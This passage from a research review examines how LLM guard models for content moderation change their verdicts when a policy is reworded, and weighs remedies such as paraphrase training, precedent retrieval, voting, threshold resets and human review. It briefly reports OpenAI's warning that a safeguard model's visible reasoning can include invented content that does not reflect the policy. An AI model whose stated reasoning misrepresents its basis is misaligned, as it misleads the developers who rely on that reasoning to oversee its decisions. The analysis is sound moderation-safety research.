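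The advice on structure agrees with Palla and colleagues' results. But OpenAI attributes the recommended length only to "early testing" and publishes no data for it. One of the guide's sample policies, on dangerous activities for teenagers, has around 800 words, so it must exceed 600 tokens, which suggests that OpenAI treats the range loosely.

Following the advice can also change what a policy requires. Deleting "generally" from "medical images are generally allowed" removes the room for exceptions, so someone who deletes it to help the model should also write down the exceptions. Compressing a long policy to 600 tokens carries the same risk on a larger scale.

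Ready-made policies, such as those released with OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), save developers some of this work. Developers who use them unchanged will at least have the same wording, but if that wording causes a mistake, it may occur in all their products.

The guide suggests testing a revised policy before release and comparing alternative definitions in production with A/B tests. An A/B test usually sends some messages to one version and the rest to the other, then compares overall results. In the ten-request example, the filter blocks 40% of requests under either wording, so an A/B test could easily miss that individual verdicts changed. Finding those changes requires running both wordings on the same messages.

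### Accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the main measure is multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and classifies a text under each of them. It gets credit for that text only if every answer matches the reference labels. The report also gives F1 scores on two public datasets. One is the moderation set OpenAI released in 2022, and the other is ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot. All figures are percentages:

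| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

As with exact matching in the SafePyramid benchmark, these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text, but with ten policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 92.6% per policy, and the internal model's 52.2% to about 93.7%. The two safeguard models scored 11 to 14 points above the general models OpenAI trained them from, so the extra training helped on this test.

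OpenAI's report doesn't test rewording. Each evaluation uses one version of its policy text, so the scores don't show how many verdicts would change if the same policy were worded differently. The report also doesn't describe reversing any rules, so it doesn't show whether the models follow a policy that contradicts their training.

The models' ranking may also depend on how the policy is worded. The safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points on the 2022 set and lost to it by 1.1 and 1.7 points on ToxicChat. OpenAI used its internal policies for the first dataset and a short handwritten prompt for the second. The texts and the policy both changed, so either could have caused the reversal.

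The model's reasoning isn't a reliable guide to how it interpreted an edit. OpenAI promotes the visible reasoning as a way for developers to understand decisions, but warns in its report that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

### Ease of revision and community governance

OpenAI presents easy revision as a major advantage of supplying the policy at run time.

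*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that editing a sentence in a prompt is a poor way to govern a community, although its simplicity is appealing. The paper's technical argument is that instructions in a prompt don't control a model reliably and are only one layer in a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the operator's. The model may therefore not follow a moderator's rules, however firm they seem.

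Moderation also involves discussing hard cases, hearing appeals and adapting rules as a community's norms change. If volunteers let a model apply the rules, they may lose the experience that helps them improve those rules. They may also start rewriting the rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues similarly worry that policy experts will favour rules a model can process easily over rules that fit the problem. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for removing someone's post.

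The paper is a short workshop paper that reports no experiments, so its technical claims depend on other research. Its general claim about reliability is well supported. Alloula and colleagues found that when a definition was altered, judges changed far fewer verdicts than the new definition required. The paper's argument about prompt stacks applies best to a general-purpose model that another company hosts. An operator that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own hardware writes the top-level instructions itself, although the model's training can still bias its verdicts towards other standards.

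Sensitivity to wording also isn't a good reason to go back to trained classifiers, which have predictive multiplicity too. Ma and colleagues found that five training runs on the same data produced very different results on the same topics. Retraining also takes longer than editing a prompt, and the new classifier needs testing as well. Developers are therefore right that prompts are easier to revise, but checking how an edit changed the verdicts still takes work, and operators may be tempted to skip it because editing is so easy.

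The argument about appeals would hold even for a model with perfectly stable verdicts, since users would still need someone to appeal to. Unstable verdicts make the problem worse. If a platform removes a post that the filter would have allowed under an equivalent wording of the rule, citing the rule doesn't fully explain the removal. Palla and colleagues point out that it can be hard to determine whether an unwanted result came from the policy's language, the model's interpretation or both.

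### How Uber tests an edit

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful way to edit rules, in a system that protects Uber's customer-facing AI agents. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads lists of the requests and responses that an agent should allow or block, then returns a single decision. Uber changes the system mainly by editing these lists.

The team leaves the list in use unchanged and edits a copy. Before making changes, they divide example messages into a discovery pool, which they use to find mistakes and propose edits, and separate pools for testing the new list. They keep near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in one pool, so the new list can't score well just because its writers have already seen almost the same message.

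One test pool contains clear cases that the guardrail should always get right, a second contains attacks and borderline cases, and a third contains samples from live traffic. For most of the live samples, a stronger model first proposes a label without access to the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The new list must meet preset standards on all three pools and pass a human review.

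Uber then runs the new list in "shadow mode" on a sample of live messages, without affecting users, and the team examines the cases where the new and current lists lead to different decisions. If the results are good, Uber applies the new list to a limited share of traffic before using it fully. The old list stays available in case something goes wrong. The system also logs the policy version behind each decision.

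Pal and colleagues tested the benefit of revising a list on their own benchmark of messages to and from four fictional agents. They split it into three parts and scored each version of the list on a part that had not informed it:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful or off-topic messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
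| Third | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The first revision clearly helped, but it is less certain that the second did, because each version was tested on different messages. If each test used about 667 messages, a third of the 2,000 in the main evaluation, the standard error of the difference between the last two accuracies is about 1 percentage point, larger than the 0.6-point gain.

These revisions changed the rules' meaning by narrowing some permissions and clarifying others, so they don't measure sensitivity to rewording. Another of Pal and colleagues' comparisons comes closer. Their best list of allowed requests already includes an instruction to block everything else, so adding a list of forbidden requests should change no verdicts unless the two lists conflict. With the second list added, the number of legitimate messages blocked rose from 36 to 82, and the number of harmful or off-topic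 ones allowed fell from 47 to 20, so at least 73 of the 2,000 verdicts (3.7%) changed. Some of those changes could reflect real conflicts between the lists, which Pal and colleagues try to remove because they make the model less certain.

Uber's procedure would work equally well for an edit meant only to tidy the prose. Shadow mode is especially useful for this because it compares two lists on the same messages, which reveals changes that cancel out in the overall scores. Pal and colleagues don't report how many such changes they found. They report that the live system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block, but they publish no counts behind these figures and withhold the production prompt for security reasons. The benchmark and its lists are public, so other researchers could reword the lists and count how many decisions change.

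### Missing records from live systems

Researchers often treat it as established that policy wording affects moderation, and *Case as Judge* (2026) does so in proposing moderation by precedent. But none of these companies has published a log showing how verdicts on live traffic changed after it reworded a policy without changing its meaning.

Even internal records may be poor. Palla and colleagues point out that documenting every change of punctuation is a burden, but leaving out small changes makes it hard to trace how enforcement has shifted. They suggest a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records each edit and the reason for it.

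A version history alone wouldn't measure the effect of rewording. If a platform blocks 2.0% of messages in the week before an edit and 2.3% in the week after, the cause could be the new wording or a change in what people posted. A useful log would contain the verdicts under both wordings on the same messages, and a rerun of the old wording to measure noise. Uber's shadow mode already produces the verdicts under both wordings.

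Such a log would probably show a lower flip rate than the published experiments, because live traffic should contain a smaller share of borderline cases. The flips could still affect many people. On a platform with 10 million messages a day, an excess flip rate of 0.1% would mean a net 10,000 changed decisions daily. A company could publish these counts without revealing its policy or any user's messages.

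## Remedies that have been tested

Developers can try to make a model less sensitive to wording, take the rule's text out of the decision, or check a verdict under more than one wording. The methods below deal with the rules, unlike the training method of Pinneri and Louizos, which varied the text being judged. Most tests of these methods measure accuracy, but a model can become more accurate under new rules without giving more consistent verdicts when someone rewords an old one.

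### Training on thousands of policies

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025, *DynaGuard*) trained a guard model on a large variety of policies to keep it from ignoring the one it is given. They wrote about 500 rules by hand for many kinds of businesses, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined the rules into 40,000 policies, and a language model paraphrased the rules in each policy to avoid duplicates. The policies have an average of 6.4 rules, so each rule appears in about 50 policies on average, often in different words.

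Their comparison of training data used Qwen3-4B. The F1 scores below come from WildGuard, a test of conventional harms, and DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with rules that don't occur in the training data:

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Conventional safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

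Hoover and colleagues more than doubled a model's score on unfamiliar rules by training it on custom policies and paraphrases of them instead of conventional safety data. The two kinds of data also differ in subject matter and conversation length, so the paraphrasing may have contributed little. To isolate its effect, they would have needed to train a model on the same policies without the paraphrases.

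They also wrote new conversations for each policy. The training data therefore included many wordings of a rule, but it wasn't designed to pair the same conversation with two of them. The rule-deletion test by Li and colleagues showed that the resulting guard model does not reliably use its rules.

### One text under several versions of a rule

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, built training data in which the same item appears under different rules. SingGuard is a family of guard models for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its developers showed each item with the full policy, part of it or a single rule. They merged, rewrote and retitled rules, and changed the layout. They also made edits that changed a rule's meaning, such as widening its scope or adding an exemption, and relabelled the items under the edited rule.

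For an invented example, suppose an airline cancels a customer's flight and its chatbot tells her, "We will refund your fare in full." The model has to give a verdict and, if the answer is unsafe, the title of the violated rule:

| Version | Title and rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Refunds: The assistant must not promise a refund. | Unsafe, "Refunds" |
| Equivalent rewrite | Repayment: Promising a refund is forbidden to the assistant. | Unsafe, "Repayment" |
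| Added exemption | Refunds: The assistant must not promise a refund unless the airline cancelled the flight. | Safe |

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 under the original, 0.6 under the rewrite and 0.8 under the version with the exemption, where the correct verdict is "safe". Ordinary training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct verdict, so the penalties are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. The largest penalty teaches the model to apply the exemption, and the next largest brings its verdict under the rewrite closer to its verdict under the original.

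A model could get all three right by learning that "unless" means "safe", so the training data also needs a conversation in which the customer cancelled her own trip, which makes the promise unsafe under every version. Bai and colleagues included both edits that reverse the verdict and edits that leave it unchanged.

Grading the model on the title gives it another incentive to read the rules, since "Refunds" is a wrong answer once the title has been changed to "Repayment". But this incentive is fairly weak in the second stage of training, which rewards the model for good answers, because the correct title accounts for only 0.2 of the reward and the correct verdict for 0.8.

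The test has 2,000 items in four equal groups. Each group combines the label that an item has under SingGuard's default policy with the correct label under the rules supplied. This table compares the accuracy, in percent, of SingGuard in its reasoning mode with that of a general-purpose model:

| Default label and correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, still unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
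| Safe, still safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe, now safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe, now unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 74.2 |

SingGuard improved only in the two groups where the correct verdict is "unsafe". When an item was harmful by default but none of the supplied rules covered it, SingGuard still flagged it 28% of the time, slightly more often than the general model did. The training helped SingGuard enforce new restrictions but apparently did not help it drop old ones, which it would need to do when an operator relaxes a policy.

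None of the four groups compares two equivalent wordings, so the test measures steerability, not the excess flip rate. The developers ran ablations, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. Average accuracy was 70.9% after the first stage of training and 74.2% after the second. The ablations don't include a model trained on rules with fixed wording, so they don't show whether rewriting the rules helped.

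Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a larger model writes new rules that either keep or reverse the verdict on an existing text. On a test with newly added e-commerce rules, the resulting guard model's precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.84. On a second test, which widened or narrowed existing categories, its precision was only 0.65 and its recall 0.89. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.95 on the second test. A general model that flagged almost everything in that test had a precision of 0.50, so about half of the cases were probably violations. If so, YuFeng-XGuard flagged about 48% of the texts it should have allowed, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged about 88%.

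These models therefore seem to follow a new rule much more easily than a change to the boundary of one they have already learned. Alloula and colleagues similarly found that their judges followed a rule against ball sports more readily than an altered definition of harm.

### Changing the list and naming the rule

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and trained a guard model, the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), on about 40,000 records. For records from general safety datasets, they drew between four and ten rules at random, always including any that the text violated, and shuffled them. In 30% of cases they added one or two rules from another dataset's list. The model has to give the number of each violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 2".

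Shuffling the list of rules changes the number of the correct rule but not the verdict. A rule on illegal drugs might be number 2 in one example and number 9 in the next, so a model that has memorised positions gets the answer wrong. The wording of each rule varies less, because Li and colleagues rewrote each category of harm only once, as a one-sentence command. Most of the variety in wording comes from mixing datasets that describe similar harms differently.

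LPG goes through ten internal steps before it writes a verdict, four on the user's intention and six on the relevant rules. Each step feeds a vector back into the model without producing any words. LPG takes 0.75 seconds per text on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for DynaGuard-4B and 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B when it writes out its reasoning.

To test the model, Li and colleagues altered DynaBench in two ways. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples, and in 30% of the unsafe ones they deleted every violated rule and changed the correct answer to "safe". Accuracy, in percent, was:

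| Model | Original DynaBench | Altered DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8 | 59.5 |
| LPG-4B | 73.9 | 72.2 |

DynaGuard-4B lost 12 points of accuracy on the altered test, while LPG lost less than 2. This is the best evidence among these models that varying the rules in training makes a guard steadier, but the test combines a change that should not affect verdicts with one that should reverse them. Overall accuracy can also be misleading here. Qwen3-4B gained 6 points, probably because it rarely flags anything and so scores higher when correct answers change from "unsafe" to "safe".

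On the altered test, LPG scores 0.37 points higher than the larger DynaGuard-8B, a difference of two conversations out of 543. Its much bigger lead in the paper's overall average comes from another benchmark, GuardSet-X, for which LPG had 7,491 training records.

In one ablation, a model trained on the same records but without the ten internal steps scored 68.1% on the altered test, 4 points below LPG but almost 9 above DynaGuard-4B, which also started from a Qwen3 model. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the internal reasoning, although the ablated model's data differs from DynaGuard-4B's in content as well as in how much the lists vary. Li and colleagues did not train a version with unshuffled lists or one that gives a verdict without naming a rule. They measured how consistent four other models were when the rules were reordered, but they don't give that figure for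 LPG.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with fixed rules and the other with equivalent rewrites of those rules. It would then compare their excess flip rates on new rewordings that people had certified. It would also check that both copies still changed their verdicts when a rule's meaning changed.

### Deciding by precedent

A filter can avoid sensitivity to a rule's wording by not taking the rule as input. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also known as *Case as Judge*, describes such a system for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, or RedNote. The system classifies each new post by its similarity to a library of posts that moderators have labelled.

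A model called NoteCap first turns the new post into a structured description containing its topic, its main claim and the original phrases most likely to matter. A second model converts the description into a vector, and the system finds the 16 library cases with the closest vectors. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its label. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

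When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases. Suppose 12 of the 16 cases are similar enough to vote, with 7 for "high risk" and 5 for "safe". A new exemption covers three of the seven. Once moderators relabel those three, the vote is 8 to 4 for "safe", and the post is classified as safe. If they find only one of the three, the vote is 6 to 6 and the result depends on a tie-break.

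Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A set of new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the dataset. Precision and recall, averaged over the four levels, were:

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a written policy | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
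| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (trained classifier with retrieved examples) | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than 2 points, while the two trained classifiers lost between 11 and 14. But the difference may be due more to CaseLaw's access to new labels than to its use of precedent. A model that is right on 77% of posts and keeps applying the old policy after a fifth of the labels change should still be right on about 62%, plus a few points where the new labels happen to match its old mistakes. The fine-tuned model's scores of about 65% are what one would expect if it had never seen the new labels. A fairer test would retrain it on the relabelled cases that CaseLaw used.

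Those labels also require the most work. If the changed posts are spread evenly over the dataset, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed a new label. At a minute each, that is more than 130 hours, not counting the cases that moderators check and leave unchanged. Editing a sentence in a prompt takes a minute, but the general model that was given its policy in writing was by far the least accurate.

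Rewording the policy can't affect CaseLaw's verdicts until someone changes the case library. NoteCap also keeps results very stable between runs. Over five runs, the five closest cases stayed the same for every post. When three large general-purpose models were each used in place of NoteCap, the closest cases changed for between 8% and 23% of posts. The policy's wording can still influence the moderators who label the cases, though probably less than it influences a model, judging by the human baseline from Subasic and colleagues.

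Much of the sensitivity to wording is replaced by sensitivity to the choice of cases. With a library of 40,000 distinct cases, evenly divided among the labels, macro F1 was 83.8. It fell to 64.0 with 1,000 cases and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro F1 fell to 69.3, and the system found 51% of the posts in its weakest category, down from 77%.

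A careful operator would avoid defects this large, so they aren't comparable to a rewording that keeps the same meaning. A comparable test would use two libraries of equal size and quality, drawn at random from the same labelled posts. Counting the posts that receive different verdicts under the two libraries would show how much a verdict depends on which precedents the operator happened to keep.

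### Voting over several wordings

An operator who can't tell which of several equivalent wordings is best could use all of them and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of texts under each of three wordings, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three verdicts are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Using a panel of three wordings instead of one lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It also makes verdicts steadier, since two single wordings would disagree on 18% of texts and two separate panels on only 5.4%.

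Real errors aren't independent across wordings. Suppose the judge has a 10% error rate and gets 6% of texts wrong under every wording, perhaps because it applies a fixed notion of harm instead of that part of the policy, while its other errors occur independently under each wording. The vote then reduces the error rate only to about 6.5%, and adding more wordings can't bring it below 6%. The vote is unanimous on the texts it always gets wrong, so agreement among wordings doesn't show that the judge followed the rule.

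Voting also helps least with the texts that flip most easily. If a judge returns the wrong verdict on a borderline text under 40% of possible wordings, a majority vote across three wordings chosen at random is still wrong 35% of the time. The vote can also be biased, for instance if the same model wrote all the rewordings and always placed the exceptions first.

The evidence for combining wordings comes from zero-shot classifiers. Kumar and colleagues pooled about ten descriptions of each label, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues averaged over several templates, though the average sometimes missed an emotion that at least one template had identified. Voting over wordings is better regarded as a proposal for guard models that read a written policy. A good test would compare the combined verdicts from two sets of wordings that don't overlap, because comparing a set's verdict with that of one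 of its own wordings would exaggerate their agreement.

Using three wordings takes three times as much computing as using one. An operator could avoid most of the extra computing by using the additional wordings only when the first verdict is uncertain. SingGuard does something similar with its reasoning. It stops after the word "safe" or "unsafe" if the probability of that word is high enough, and otherwise reasons through the rules. This took 0.67 seconds per item on average, compared with 7.28 when it always reasoned, so it probably reasoned on fewer than one item in ten. Accuracy on the test with changing rules was 73.8%, almost the same as with constant reasoning. But this arrangement doesn't recheck wrong verdicts given with high confidence, and Bai and colleagues warn that the model's confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar material.

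### Resetting the threshold

If a rewording shifts every score by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores every verdict. The word-bias correction by Liusie and colleagues works this way for two labels.

An operator can reset a threshold without labelled examples after a rewording that keeps the same meaning. Suppose a filter flags 50 of 1,000 stored messages under the old wording and 80 under the new one. The operator can raise the threshold until the filter flags 50 again. If the scores shifted uniformly, these are the same 50 messages. If only 40 are the same, 20 verdicts still differ (10 new flags and 10 lost ones), and no single threshold will remove all the differences.

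This shortcut fails when an edit changes the rule's meaning. An exemption for cancelled flights, for example, should reduce the number of flagged messages, and lowering the threshold to restore the old number would make the filter flag other messages in place of the exempted ones. The operator then needs many examples labelled under the new rule, because with 1,000 harmless messages, an estimated false-alarm rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

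Resetting the threshold also requires a meaningful score, which not every judge provides. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives a probability for the category it chooses and lets the operator set a separate threshold for each category. All its experiments used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. Lu and colleagues chose a similarity threshold for each case by weighing missed violations against false alarms. Both tuned thresholds for accuracy, and neither measured how many flips a new threshold would undo after a rewording.

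### Sending disagreements to a person

An operator can also run the judge with two wordings and have a person decide when the verdicts differ. This requires no score or retraining. Like a vote, it misses texts that the judge gets wrong under both wordings, because nobody reviews them.

The review workload depends on how often the wordings produce different verdicts. On a service with 100,000 messages a day, a disagreement rate of 2% would produce 2,000 reviews. At a minute each, they would take 33 hours, or the full working day of about four people. Weng and colleagues' Judge Card would let an operator estimate the disagreement rate in advance by adding the excess flip rate to the rerun noise. If most of the disagreement is noise, many of the reviews will be of texts on which the judge's verdict might have changed between runs of a single wording.

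Comparing the old and new wordings once, before an edit takes effect, as in Uber's shadow mode, takes much less work than comparing them on every message. At the same 2% rate, 10,000 stored messages would leave reviewers 200 to read.
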